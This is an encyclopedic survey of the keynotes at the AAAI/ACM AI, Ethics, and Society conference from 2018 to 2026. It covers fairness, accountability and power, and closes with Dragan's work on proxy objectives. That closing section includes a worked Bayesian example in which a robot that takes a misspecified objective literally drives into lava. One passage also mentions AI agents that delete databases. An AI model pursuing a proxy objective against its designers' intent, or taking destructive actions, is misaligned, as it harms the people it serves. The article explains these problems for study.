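# Keynotes of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, 2018–2026

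## What is the AIES conference, and who has given its keynotes?

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual academic meeting on the moral and social effects of artificial intelligence. Its organisers are two professional bodies, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which covers computing as a whole. The conference first met in New Orleans in February 2018 and most recently in Malmö in October 2026. Most of the programme consists of papers that researchers submit and reviewers select. The organisers also invite a few people each year to address the whole conference. They called these addresses "invited talks" at the early editions and "keynotes" at the later ones.

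A keynote gets far more time in the programme than a paper does. In Oxford in 2022, each invited speaker had 45 minutes plus 15 for questions, while the twelve papers in the first contributed session shared an hour. The organisers also choose the keynote speakers themselves, so the list of keynotes is decent evidence of what they wanted their community to hear.

### Founding, organisation and growth

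AAAI and ACM gave their reasons for the conference in a launch notice, *New Conference*, from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI). As AI spread, they wrote, it raised concerns about value alignment, biased data, regulation and lost jobs. Value alignment means making an AI system pursue what people want or ought to want, rather than a faulty statement of it. They thought only an effort across many disciplines could deal with such problems, so they invited philosophers, economists, lawyers, psychologists and historians as well as computer scientists. Journals in some fields refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings, so authors could choose to publish only a one-page abstract in the proceedings and save the full paper for a journal.

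The notice lists twelve topics, which cover both AI ethics and AI safety, two kinds of research that later became more separate. AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI, in practice mostly on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated power. AI safety is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of human control. The list includes "Fairness and Transparency in AI systems" from the first field, and "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" from the second.

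Programme chairs from different disciplines run the selection of papers. The first four were Francesca Rossi for AI, Gary Marchant for law, Jason Furman for jobs and Huw Price for philosophy, as Benjamin Kuipers and Nicholas Mattei recorded in a retrospective in the SIGAI newsletter, AI Matters' *Annotated Table of Contents* (2018). Caliskan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, still describe chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. The number of chairs has varied, with four in 2022 and three in 2024 and 2025.

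The first edition was a small meeting attached to AAAI's main conference, and it sold out with more than 300 registrations. Das and Green (2024), in *AIES-24 Preface*, report that it had 57 papers; by 2024 AIES stood on its own, and reviewers accepted 150 of 468 papers. According to AIES's *The Program Guide* (2025), submissions stayed between 211 and 278 from 2019 to 2023, then roughly doubled in 2024 and rose by another 60% in 2025, when reviewers accepted 238 of 748. (For 2018, the guide lists 57 accepted papers in its text but 61 in its table.) The programme committee, which reviews the papers, grew from 44 people to 690.

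As the number of accepted papers grew, the number of keynotes fell from five in 2018 to two in 2025. That is a change from one keynote for about every twelve accepted papers to one for every 119. With so few keynotes, a single invitation can change a year's lineup considerably, so a trend drawn from two or three speakers deserves some suspicion.

### The speakers

AIES announced 35 keynotes for its nine editions. The table leaves out panels, including the 2023 panel whose members AIES called "keynote panelists". Some of the longer titles appear without their subtitles.

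| Edition | Speaker | Title of the talk |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, 1–3 February 2018 | Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad | The Moral Machine Experiment: 40 Million Decisions and the Path to Universal Machine Ethics |
| | Carol Rose | AI, Civil Rights, and Civil Liberties: Can Law Keep Pace with Technology? |
| | Richard Freeman | The Great AI/Robot Jobs Scare: reality of automation fear redux |
| | Patrick Lin | AI Decisions, Risk, and Ethics: Beyond Value Alignment |
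| | Tenzin Priyadarshi | Ethics, Empathy and Extended Intelligence |
| Honolulu, 27–28 January 2019 | Ryan Calo | How We Talk About AI (And Why It Matters) |
| | Susan Athey | Guiding and Implementing AI |
| | Anca Dragan | Specifying AI Objectives as a Human-AI Collaboration Problem |
| | David Danks | The Value of Trustworthy AI |
| New York, 7–8 February 2020 (opening keynote on 6 February) | Charlton McIlwain | Computerize the Race Problem? Why We Must Plan for a Just AI Future |
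| | Frank Pasquale | Machines Judging Humans: The Promise and Perils of Formalizing Evaluative Criteria |
| | Gina Neff | From Bad Users and Failed Uses to Responsible Technologies |
| | Anita Gurumurthy | The AI-development connection – a view from the South |
| | Peter Dabrock | How to Put the Data Subject's Sovereignty into Practice. Ethical Considerations and Governance Perspectives |
| Virtual, 19–21 May 2021 | Ifeoma Ajunwa | A Veil of Ignorance for Automated Decision-Making |
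| | Timnit Gebru | Moving beyond the Fairness Rhetoric in AI |
| | Arvind Narayanan | The ethics of datasets: moving forward requires stepping back |
| Oxford, 1–3 August 2022 | Inioluwa Deborah Raji | From Algorithmic Audits to Actual Accountability |
| | Ronald Arkin | Robots that Need to Mislead: Biologically-inspired Machine Deception |
| | Shannon Vallor | The AI Mirror: Reclaiming our Humanity in an Age of Machine Thinking |
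| | Abeba Birhane (cancelled) | The Limits of Fairness |
| | Bertram Malle | Beyond Fairness and Explanation: Foundations of Trustworthiness of Artificial Agents |
| | Karen Levy | RoboTruckers: The Double Threat of AI for Low-Wage Work |
| Montréal, 8–10 August 2023 | Annette Zimmermann | The Generative AI Deployment Rush: How to Democratize the Politics of Pace |
| | Jamie Morgenstern | Changing distributions and preferences in learning systems |
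| | Paola Ricaurte Quijano | AI for/by the majority world |
| San Jose, 21–23 October 2024 | Diyi Yang | No title in the schedule |
| | David Danks | No title in the schedule |
| | danah boyd | No title in the schedule |
| Madrid, 20–22 October 2025 | Miriam Fernandez | Responsible AI and the Urgent Challenge of Technology-Facilitated Gender-Based Violence |
| | Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | The Future of AI Ethics |
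| Malmö, 12–14 October 2026 | Sandra Wachter | How geopolitics, deregulation, and the AI hype cycle threaten human rights protection |
| | Irina Shklovski | Why can't we get it right? |
| | Stefan Larsson | Chasing the Moving Target: AI Governance in the Nordic Public Sector |
| | Tadayoshi Kohno | The Last Quarter Century of Computer Security Research |

The 2020 website lists the McIlwain talk twice, and the second listing could be mistaken for a sixth talk. The talk is in the ordinary list of invited talks and also has a separate page as the "AIES Opening Keynote", on the evening before the dates on the conference's home page. AIES (2020) gives the same title and abstract for this opening keynote, a public event at a New York University cinema. The year's other public evening combined poetry, discussion and dance, and had no keynote.

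The other case is Abeba Birhane's talk in Oxford. AIES's *The Program Guide* (2022) marks both the talk and its question time "CANCELLED", but the abstract still appeared in the proceedings. Anyone who works from dblp's bibliography of those proceedings, *AIES 2022* (2022), will therefore count a talk that Birhane did not give there. (The same record misdates the Oxford meeting to May 2021, when the virtual edition took place.) In total, 35 talks were announced and at most 34 took place. There were also 35 announced speakers, because two people shared the first talk of 2018 and David Danks appears twice.

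In 2018 the organisers assigned the keynote slots by field. AIES's *Invited Talks* (2018) lists Rahwan and Awad for AI, Rose for AI and law, Freeman for AI and jobs, and Lin for AI and philosophy; Priyadarshi's closing talk has no field attached. The four fields match those of the four programme chairs, so each chair probably filled one slot. AIES's *Invited talks* (2019) doesn't label the talks by field, but the four speakers were still a law professor, a roboticist, an economist and a philosopher. The 2020 keynotes did not follow this pattern. The speakers in AIES's *Invited talks* (2020) were a theologian, a lawyer, a sociologist, a media scholar and the director of a campaigning organisation, with no computer scientist.

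The 2018 conference assigned keynote slots by discipline. AI safety is a set of problems rather than a discipline, so it had no slot of its own, even though "Controlling AI" was on the founding list of topics. A keynote would cover safety only if the speaker invited for AI, law, economics or philosophy chose to discuss it.

Most of the speakers are academics, but Carol Rose came from the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Anita Gurumurthy from IT for Change, which works on digital technology and social justice. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had recently fired as co-lead of its ethical AI team, appeared as co-founder of the group Black in AI. Jamie Morgenstern held posts at a university and Amazon, and danah boyd at a university and Microsoft. All ten speakers at the first two editions worked at institutions in the United States, while the two in Madrid came from the Open University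 in Britain and the University of Pretoria.

A few keynote speakers also helped to run the conference. Ryan Calo, who spoke in 2019, and Annette Zimmermann, who spoke in 2023, were both programme co-chairs in 2022. Shannon Vallor chaired the session in which Danks spoke in 2019, sat on the steering committee according to AIES's *Steering Committee* (2020), and gave a keynote in 2022. Danks gave a second keynote in 2024 and was on the programme committee that year.

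That makes four people out of 35, so invitations were not limited to insiders. There are looser ties as well. Raji had a contributed paper on the same Oxford programme as the keynote, and Tadayoshi Kohno, a keynote speaker in Malmö, had co-written a paper for Madrid with Aylin Caliskan, an editor of the Malmö proceedings. This is ordinary for an academic conference, where organisers tend to invite people whose work they know. But it means the choice of speakers partly reflects who the organisers' colleagues were, and an invitation is not necessarily a considered judgement on what matters in AI.

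### How good the record is

AIES published an abstract for every talk at the first four editions, though Ajunwa's is only two sentences long. AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2021) also links to a video of each talk it lists. The Oxford programme guide has only titles, but the proceedings give each of the six talks a page. The record is patchy after Oxford. AIES's *Keynotes and panelists* (2023) has an abstract for Morgenstern but only titles for Zimmermann and Ricaurte. AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2025) has full abstracts for both Madrid speakers. Smith's *What’s on the programme at #AIES2026?* (2026) lists the titles of all four Malmö talks, and AIES's *Keynote Speakers* (2026) has a long abstract for at least Wachter's.

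Speakers usually write their abstracts some time before the event, and the talk can turn out differently. The two can be compared for 2018, because Kuipers and Mattei described all five talks after hearing them. Freeman's abstract argued for policies that would spread the ownership of robots widely, while in AI Matters Kuipers and Mattei emphasized earlier automation scares that came to nothing. Freeman may well have covered both, but someone with only one of these sources would describe the talk differently. For most of the later talks the abstract is the main evidence, so it is safer to treat it as what the speaker planned to argue.

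The main gap in the record is the 2024 conference in San Jose. AIES (2024) lists hour-long keynotes by Diyi Yang of Stanford University on the first morning, David Danks of the University of California San Diego on the second, and danah boyd of Microsoft Research and Georgetown University just before the closing remarks on the third day. The schedule gives no titles or abstracts, and neither the chairs' preface to the proceedings nor AIhub's *#AIES2024 conference schedule* (2024), a notice on a news site about AI research, adds anything beyond names and affiliations. All three speakers have lectured widely elsewhere, and Danks had already given an AIES keynote on trustworthy AI, but those talks don't show what they said in San Jose. Any sorting of the keynotes by subject is therefore limited to the other 32 talks and leaves out 2024, which fell in the middle of the period when generative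 AI was changing the field fastest.

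## What did the keynotes say about fairness, accountability and power?

More than half of the 32 keynotes with a known subject concern harm that AI already does to people, and who should answer for it. Some speakers wanted to make automated decisions fairer, others focused on the institutions that make those decisions, and others asked who should hold power over AI. They disagreed about where the real problem lies, and their positions existed side by side rather than following one another. According to the AIES abstract, Carol Rose was already asking in 2018 who gets to decide what people do with AI, and how. Five years later, Jamie Morgenstern was still working on the mathematics of unfair predictions.

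### Making decisions fairer

In this research, fairness means that automated decisions do not wrongly disadvantage people or groups. It has several competing formal definitions. One requires a system to approve the same share of *qualified* people in every group, and another requires it to approve the same share of *all* people in every group. If the groups differ in the share of their members who qualify, a system that approves exactly the qualified people meets the first definition but fails the second, and choosing between the definitions requires an argument about justice.

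Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor who studies technology in the workplace, looked for such an argument in the work of the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it, including their class, race and talents. Behind this "veil of ignorance", even a selfish person has reason to care about the worst-off, because they might be one of them. According to the short AIES abstract, Ajunwa asked in a 2021 talk whether a Rawlsian approach could explain why automated decisions are biased and offer a way forward.

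There are two ways to apply the veil of ignorance to something like automated hiring. One is to hide each applicant's race and sex from the algorithm. This often fails, because a postcode or a gap in employment can carry much of the same information. The other is to put the people who choose the system behind the veil. An employer who didn't know which applicant they would be would want to know how the system treats someone with a disability or a career break, and would probably want a right of appeal.

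The second reading is closer to Rawls and fits better with Ajunwa's other work. The Berkman Klein Center's *Beware Automated Hiring* (2019) quotes an op-ed in which Ajunwa called for new laws and mandates to stop hiring platforms from worsening discrimination. *Artificial Intelligence, Afrofuturism, and Economic Justice* (Ajunwa, 2024) uses the figure of the "sacrificial lamb" to argue for regulating AI for the good of all, not a select few. Nobody behind a veil would agree to an arrangement that sacrifices a few people if they might be among them.

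The obvious objection is that Rawls meant these ideas for a society's basic institutions, not for small decisions, and called his principle about the worst-off a macro principle. A defender of Ajunwa could reply that a platform which screens applicants for thousands of employers is more like an institution than like a single manager. But that reply works only for very large platforms, and it is a better argument for legislation than for any particular change to one firm's software.

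For a small firm that screens only its own applicants, the objection stands.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, spoke in 2021 about benchmark datasets, the shared collections of data on which machine learning researchers compare their methods. These researchers depend on such datasets more than researchers in most other fields do. The datasets can violate people's privacy, and can underrepresent or leave out whole populations. Narayanan argued that a debate about the duties of those who make and use datasets should start from what the datasets are good for. His central claim was that a dataset's potential harms depend on the role it plays. He counted at least six roles, but the abstract of his talk doesn't list them.

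Narayanan thought one could reduce the harms of benchmarks and still keep what is scientifically valuable about them, because some of the harms depend on how the data is used. For example, if a collection of face photographs includes few dark-skinned people, researchers who use it only to compare two learning methods may still correctly identify the better one. If a company trains a product on the same photographs, the product will probably make more mistakes on dark-skinned customers. A licence that allows research and forbids commercial use would prevent much of that harm. It would do little for privacy, because the people in the photographs may object to both uses if nobody asked them.

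Timnit Gebru, at the same conference, was much more critical of the research itself, arguing that papers on fairness were multiplying while academics did not confront the structural issues at the root of the problem. Gebru said this harmed people in the communities that researchers treat as "subjects". Two talks scheduled for Oxford in 2022 also had titles that went beyond fairness: Abeba Birhane's "The Limits of Fairness", which was cancelled, and Bertram Malle's talk on trustworthiness.

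Gebru was speaking to a research community, which can act on this kind of critique by changing whom it hires, whose money it takes and whether the people it studies have a say. No engineer can make these changes alone, and engineers often complain that such critiques give them little to act on, because they can't put a structural cause into code as they can a fairness measure. The complaint has some force, since Gebru's abstract promises changes that the community should advocate but doesn't name them.

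In 2019, Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, had given a more practical talk on how an organisation can use AI fairly and still achieve its objectives. According to AIES, Athey began with causal inference, the statistics of telling causes from correlations. This matters in hiring because an employer has no record of how the applicants it rejected would have performed. A model trained on the employer's records can repeat old mistakes without anyone noticing. Athey then discussed how to reward human and artificial decision-makers, and how to divide tasks and authority between them. A fair model achieves little if the manager who can overrule it earns a bonus for something other than fairness. Athey's framework covers the whole organisation but takes its objectives as given, and Gebru would want to question those objectives.

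Morgenstern's 2023 talk was about distribution shift, in which the data a system is used on differ from the data it learned from. This can cause a system to fail even when the organisation using it is careful. The AIES abstract describes three ways this happens with data about people, each of which needs its own modelling. Someone may join datasets from different contexts, people may choose which systems get their data, and a system's recommendations may change what people want.

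An invented example shows how a shift can affect a fairness guarantee. A lender's system approves 90% of qualified applicants with a long credit history and 40% of those with a short one. When the lender tests the system, 80 of every 100 qualified applicants in both group A and group B have a long history. The system approves 72 of those 80 and 8 of the other 20, for a total of 80 in each group, so it is fair by the first definition above.

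Then a rival lender attracts many of group B's customers with long histories. Of every 100 qualified applicants from group B, only 30 now have a long history. The system approves 27 of them and 28 of the other 70, for a total of 55, compared with 80 of every 100 in group A. The system hasn't changed, and it still approves each kind of applicant at the same rate as before. The guarantee covered only the people in the test, so someone has to keep checking after the system goes into use.

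### Holding institutions to account

Checking helps only if somebody has to act on the result. Accountability means that those who build or use a system must answer for its effects, and that others can make them change it. In a 2020 keynote, Frank Pasquale, a legal scholar then at the University of Maryland, divided the work on accountability into two waves. Most of the talk's AIES abstract appears word for word in a longer essay on the LPE Project blog, *The Second Wave of Algorithmic Accountability*, which is probably a good guide to the talk.

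Researchers in the first wave try to improve existing systems. They caught technology companies showing women advertisements for lower-paying jobs, and they made it routine to demand an audit when a government or business announces a plan to use AI. Pasquale credits such pressure with policy changes such as the Australian government's partial retreat from "robodebt", its automated pursuit of supposed welfare debts. Researchers in the second wave ask whether anyone should use a given system at all and, if so, who gets to govern it.

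| System | First-wave question | Second-wave question |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Does it work as well on minorities' faces as on everyone else's? | Should the law ban it, or license it only for socially productive uses? |
| Mental health apps | Do the language data cover people with different accents and manners? | Are cheap, limited apps displacing skilled professionals too early? |
| Lending apps | Are the credit scores biased? | Does the loan itself trap or degrade the borrower? |

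The best argument for the second wave comes from lending. Pasquale cites research by Kevin Donovan and Emma Park on mobile loans in Kenya, some of which cost as much as 100% a year. A lender could offer such loans to every group on identical terms and pass any test of equal treatment. Pasquale also mentions an Indian app that lowered the scores of people who took part in political activity, and more accurate data would only have made it better at penalizing them.

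Pasquale thought the two waves mostly helped each other. Critics who slowed deployment gave reformers time to fix things, and reformers made the public aware of AI's faults. But Pasquale expected clashes over technologies like facial recognition. Someone who wants it to make fewer errors on minorities will want more minority faces in the database, and someone who finds it oppressive will oppose adding them. In a passage that Kalbag quotes in *Algorithms alone can't meaningfully hold other algorithms accountable*, Pasquale traced the dispute to a disagreement about whom algorithms should be accountable to. Engineers and technocrats will usually ask for more comprehensive data, while the public may ask whether the tool should exist.

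This is another answer to the engineers' complaint, since a ban, a licence and a refusal to do the research are all definite actions. But they also have drawbacks. A ban on high-interest lending apps, for example, could leave some borrowers with no lender. Pasquale, following the legal scholar Abbye Atkinson, responds that credit is sometimes a poor substitute for social provision. That may well be true, but it doesn't help a borrower whose government provides neither.

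Deborah Raji's keynote in Oxford was about algorithmic audits, the favoured tool of the first wave. An audit is a structured examination of a system's behaviour or effects, by its owner or by outsiders. Michael Paulus, who attended, wrote in AI and Faith's *Conference Report from AI, Ethics and Society* that Raji showed how audits can lead to the reform or retraction of harmful algorithms. The subtitle of *From Algorithmic Audits to Actual Accountability* (Raji, 2022) mentions "practical roadblocks" along the way, which Raji's other work from these years describes in some detail.

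Outside auditors often can't get the data they need, and those who can may lack suitable tools. After interviewing 35 practitioners, Ojewale, Steed, Raji and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* that effective audits remain very hard to carry out. There is also little agreement on what counts as an audit. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations working in or near AI auditing, and warned that nobody can easily verify a company's claim that its product has passed an audit. Such a claim could even lend credibility to a harmful product. Ojewale, Vecchione, Raji and other colleagues (2024) sorted the audits done by regulators, law firms, journalists, academics, consultants and civil society groups, and still called the field "muddled and imprecise".

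Even a good audit may change nothing if no one has to respond to it. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji's contributed paper at the same Oxford conference, compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that their institutional design varied widely. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to produce accountability. Raji had already proposed an audit system for the United States in November 2021, which Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes. A national incident reporting system would help decide what to audit first. An independent board would set standards and certify auditors, and regulators would secure data access for certified auditors.

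Each part of the proposal removes an obstacle to auditing, but none by itself makes a company withdraw a harmful system. A regulator or court would still need the power to order that. Accountability has also become more urgent as AI systems act on their own, because an audit months later can't undo an action such as a deletion. Medsker and Virmani (2026) describe agents that delete databases, advise patients and write legal documents, with no settled answer to who is accountable for their mistakes.

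### Who holds power over AI

Gina Neff, a sociologist at Oxford, argued in 2020 that work on AI ethics was aimed at too few people. Most of the advice was for designers, on the assumption that good designers make good technology. Neff thought this covered a small part of the problem, and would cover less as AI spread. A technology's effects also depend on what people believe it can do, which Neff called its "imagined affordances", and on the institutions in which they use it. For example, a hospital might give its nurses a risk score for each patient. Nurses who take the score as advice will sometimes overrule it, but if their managers discipline them for doing so, the score in effect becomes an order, even though the software's design is the same.

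Neff wanted researchers to study AI in use, with methods from feminist theory, organisation studies and the social study of science. Scholars had been asking how to widen access to existing tools, or make them fairer and more accountable. Neff wanted them to ask the larger question of how AI rearranges power in society. A designer's fair objection that nobody can foresee every workplace rather supports Neff, because it means the responsibility can't rest with designers alone.

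Karen Levy's talk on truck drivers, two years later, is a good example of the kind of study Neff had in mind. Levy described a double threat of surveillance and automation, in which machines gradually take over the work and become mixed together with drivers rather than suddenly replacing them. Miriam Fernandez spoke in 2025 about how social media platforms, generative AI and connected household devices amplify violence against women and girls, from stalking to deepfake pornography. The AIES abstract lists social, legal and technical obstacles to protecting women and girls.

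Anita Gurumurthy, who directs the organisation IT for Change, spoke at the same conference as Neff about power between countries, treating the economics of AI and the politics of development as one subject. Gurumurthy focused on what the abstract calls the "intelligent corporation", a company organised around the pursuit of data. Gurumurthy argued that such companies and their political allies use trade deals to let data flow freely across borders, tighten trade secret protection and enclose AI-based innovation, and that they have thereby taken economic and political autonomy away from states in the global South while exploiting workers and women's bodies for data. Rules on AI must therefore, in Gurumurthy's view, deal with who owns data, who is sovereign over it and whether the economy is democratic.

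The point about trade secrets also matters for Raji's programme. If a trade agreement stops a government from demanding access to a foreign company's software, auditors certified by a local board will have little to examine. Gurumurthy's abstract is sweeping, though, and names no particular deal or country. An economist might add that open data flows also let small firms in poorer countries buy services they could never build. Gurumurthy could accept this and still object that others set the terms on which those firms buy.

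Peter Dabrock, then chair of the German Ethics Council, also spoke about data sovereignty that year, but he used the term for individuals' control over their own data. He argued that people should be able to control how their data is used throughout its processing, because older safeguards such as informed consent no longer suffice. This control would not by itself resolve Gurumurthy's complaint, because people could have it in a country with no say over the companies that process their data.

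Two other keynote speakers connected present inequalities to older ones. Charlton McIlwain recalled that civil rights activists of the 1960s had warned about computing, but that the people who built the early machines sided with industry and government and treated those activists as a problem for computers to solve. Paola Ricaurte, a co-founder of a network for "decolonizing data", used the subtitle of her 2023 talk to call for a move "from technologies of dispossession to technologies of radical care".

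Richard Freeman, an economist who was fairly cheerful about AI, gave the most concrete answer. He proposed spreading the ownership of robots, which he thought would let billions of people share in the higher productivity. This would give people income but not necessarily control, because someone with a few shares in a robot company has no real influence over what the robots do. Rose, Neff and Gurumurthy were concerned about this lack of control.

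### Responsible AI and deregulation in Malmö

By October 2026 companies and governments had spent years on principles, reviews and laws for AI, and three of the four keynote speakers in Malmö asked why the results were disappointing or under threat. Smith gives the full title of Irina Shklovski's talk as "Why can't we get it right? The challenges and limits of Responsible AI". "Responsible AI" is the usual name for efforts to build ethical principles into the development of AI. Neff's talk offers one possible answer to Shklovski's question, which is that these efforts address developers and leave out the institutions that use their systems.

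Stefan Larsson, a socio-legal scholar at Lund University, spoke about AI in the Nordic public sector under the title "Chasing the Moving Target". The title recalls his earlier talk *Foundation models in AI and the European regulation of a moving target*, which described AI governance as a pacing problem. Lawmakers can fix the details now and risk regulating technology that is already out of date, or leave the details for later and risk a law that nobody can interpret. *Flexibly unpredictable?* (Larsson, 2025) applies the same idea to the EU's AI Act, drawing on research into automated decisions by Nordic authorities. Larsson also leads a four-year programme on such decisions in Sweden and Finland, described in Södertörn University's *Automated Administration*.

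Accountability is harder in the public sector in one respect. When a welfare agency automates its decisions, the state both uses the system and sets the rules for it, and citizens can't take their case to a competing agency as a customer might switch banks.

Sandra Wachter, professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, saw a more basic danger: lawmakers were giving up on regulating AI. In the AIES abstract, Wachter says that lobbying by large technology companies has succeeded three times in Europe: in having the AI Act halted and revised, in changing the EU's data protection law, and in getting a promised directive on AI liability shelved. Politicians justify such steps by economic growth. Wachter objects that they never count the people who lose out, such as those who will have no legal recourse when AI harms them, or who will suffer from weaker rules on discrimination and the environment.

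Governments were applying some AI rules while withdrawing others, so Wachter's phrase "a new age of deregulation" is perhaps too simple. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) reported that President Trump had overturned his predecessor's executive order on safe AI, but put this under a heading about regulation entering its "enforcement phase". Wachter's point about uncounted costs still holds, because a government that estimates only the savings from a repeal doesn't know whether the repeal is worth it.

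Wachter also argued that profit and human rights need not conflict, and proposed a new basis for regulation: the public is effectively a shareholder in AI companies, and is entitled to socially beneficial technology in return for its investment. A company could answer that it already repays the public through taxes and useful products. Wachter would then have to show that the public contributed enough to deserve more. The proposal also differs from Freeman's, in which people would own actual assets. Real shareholders can usually vote as well as collect a return, but Wachter's abstract mentions only the return.

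## Which keynotes dealt with AI safety or long-term risk?

Anca Dragan's 2019 talk on giving robots the right objectives was the only AIES keynote that was clearly AI safety research. Six others touched on the subject while discussing which values a car should have, what makes a machine trustworthy, whether robots should deceive, and what AI researchers can learn from computer security. None of the 32 known titles indicates a talk on catastrophic or existential risk, and no abstract from the first four editions discusses it.

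There is also evidence, though thinner, that the Oxford and Malmö keynotes did not deal with AI safety or long-term risk. Michael Paulus's account of the five Oxford talks, for AI and Faith, mentions neither subject, and neither appears in Sandra Wachter's AIES abstract for Malmö or in the titles of the other three talks there. A speaker may still have raised human extinction in passing, and the subjects of the three San Jose talks are unknown.

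### Values for driverless cars

At the 2018 conference in New Orleans, Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad gave the first AIES keynote, on an online game called the Moral Machine. The game shows a driverless car that can't avoid a crash, and the player chooses between two outcomes, such as the death of an elderly pedestrian or of a young passenger. By varying who was at risk, the researchers could estimate how much weight players gave to things like age. According to AIES, they collected 40 million decisions from 3 million people in 200 countries and territories.

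Players differed in how strongly they held their preferences, and so did countries. Rahwan and Awad found large clusters of countries with substantially different moral preferences. The team later named these clusters Western, Eastern and Southern. Players in the Eastern cluster, for example, had a weaker preference for saving the young. The differences between countries correlated with modern institutions and older cultural traits.

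Even 40 million decisions can't show what a car should do, because a preference for saving the young may be very common and still be unfair to the old. The majority view also depends on who plays. Suppose 70% of players in one cluster would save the younger person, and 40% in another. If both clusters had the same number of players, 55% of all players would save the younger person. If the second cluster had three times as many players as the first, only 47.5% would.

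Rahwan and Awad could accept all this, since they hoped their data would help people find "socially acceptable" principles. That aim is useful, because a regulator needs to know which decisions the public would find outrageous, but it is more modest than the "universal machine ethics" in their title.

Patrick Lin, a philosopher, argued the next day that good values help a car less than one might think. Some decisions are judgement calls, neither right nor wrong, in which good values conflict and there is no broad consensus on the answer. Lin found such cases in ordinary driving, including in choosing where to drive within a lane. For example, a car between a lorry and a cyclist can protect its passenger by moving away from the lorry, but this puts the cyclist at more risk. Cars make such choices all the time, while the crashes in the Moral Machine are very rare.

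If Lin is right, someone would still have to decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist, even if the car shared its owner's values perfectly. Societies use majority votes to settle many questions that have no right answer, and one could argue that this question should be settled the same way. But an online game lacks the rules that give a vote its authority, which set who may take part and what the result will decide.

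Both talks only touch on AI safety. They are about what goals a car should have, which is part of value alignment, but not about how engineers can make sure the car pursues them.

The 2018 conference discussed superhuman AI in a public panel rather than a keynote. AIES's *Preliminary Program* (2018) lists the panel, on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence", at Tulane University on the evening before the main programme. Brent Venable of Tulane moderated. The panellists were Paula Boddington of Oxford, the economist Jason Furman of Harvard, the computer scientist Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin, and the technology ethicist Wendell Wallach of Yale.

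The panel had two and a half hours, so the organisers evidently thought the subject would interest a general audience, but they didn't give anyone an hour to make a sustained argument about it. Researchers were interested too. Abel recorded in *AAAI 2018 Notes* (2018) that a contributed paper on the risks of an AI race shared the best paper award.

### Dragan on giving robots the right objective

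Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the fact that robots were getting good at pursuing whatever objective people gave them. The AIES abstract describes two remaining problems: *how* a robot should optimize when it has to coordinate with people, and *what* it should optimize to get the behaviour people want. Dragan had mostly worked on the first, but had begun to treat the second as collaboration too. The robot has to learn the objective from what people do, such as pushing its arm, telling it which of two behaviours they prefer, or writing down a proxy objective.

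A proxy objective is the goal a designer writes down for a system, an imperfect stand-in for the goal the designer has in mind. Most robots treat it as the definition of success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which Dragan co-wrote, argued that a robot should instead treat it as evidence about the true objective. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on dirt and grass and never thinks of lava, so her objective puts no sensible value on lava. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive into the lava.

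A robot that knows where Alice tested it can do better. An objective that penalized lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests, so the robot can't infer from her leaving lava out whether she minds it. The paper compares this to ordinary conversation, where people who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, because the speaker could easily have said "all".

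The method rests on one assumption: a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is truly good *in the training environment*. Let V(w, p) be the value, judged by a possible true objective w, of the behaviour that the proxy p produces in training. By Bayes' rule, the probability that w is the true objective, given that the designer wrote p, is then

P(w | p) ∝ P(w) × exp(β · V(w, p)) / Z(w)

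P(w) is the robot's belief in w before it sees the proxy. β represents how good the robot thinks the designer is at writing objectives, and at β = 0 the proxy carries no information. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β · V(w, q)) over every proxy q the designer could have written. It makes the probabilities of these proxies add to 1, so a proxy is strong evidence only if the alternatives would have done worse.

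Here is an invented example with two candidate objectives. Under both, reaching the target is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. Under the first, lava is harmless, while under the second each square of lava costs 10 points. Alice could have written either one as her proxy, and she wrote the first. Before seeing it, the robot gave a 90% probability to "lava is harmless" and 10% to "lava costs 10". It now faces two routes:

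| Route | Steps | Lava squares | Value if lava is harmless | Value if lava costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4 | 1 | 6 | −4 |
| Detour | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose Alice tested the robot on a map without lava, where the best route took four steps. Either proxy would have produced that route, which is worth 6 points under both candidates. With β = 1, the probability that Alice would write the proxy she did is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁶) = 0.5, whichever candidate is true. So the robot learns nothing about lava, and the probability that lava takes away 10 points stays at 10%.

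Now suppose Alice had tested her proxy on the map in the table. It would have sent the robot straight ahead, and the alternative would have sent the robot on the detour. If lava is harmless, the probability that she writes her proxy is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴), or about 0.88. If the penalty for lava is 10, the probability is e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁴), or about 0.0003. The probability that the penalty is 10 therefore falls from 10% to about 1 in 24,000. Alice wrote the same proxy in both cases, but it is evidence about lava only if she saw what the robot did near lava.

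After the test without lava, the straight route is worth 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−4) = 5 points on average, against 4 for the detour, so a robot that maximizes the average would drive through the lava. The more cautious robot in the paper draws a sample of candidates according to their probabilities and picks the route whose worst result across the sample is best. If the sample includes "lava costs 10", it takes the detour.

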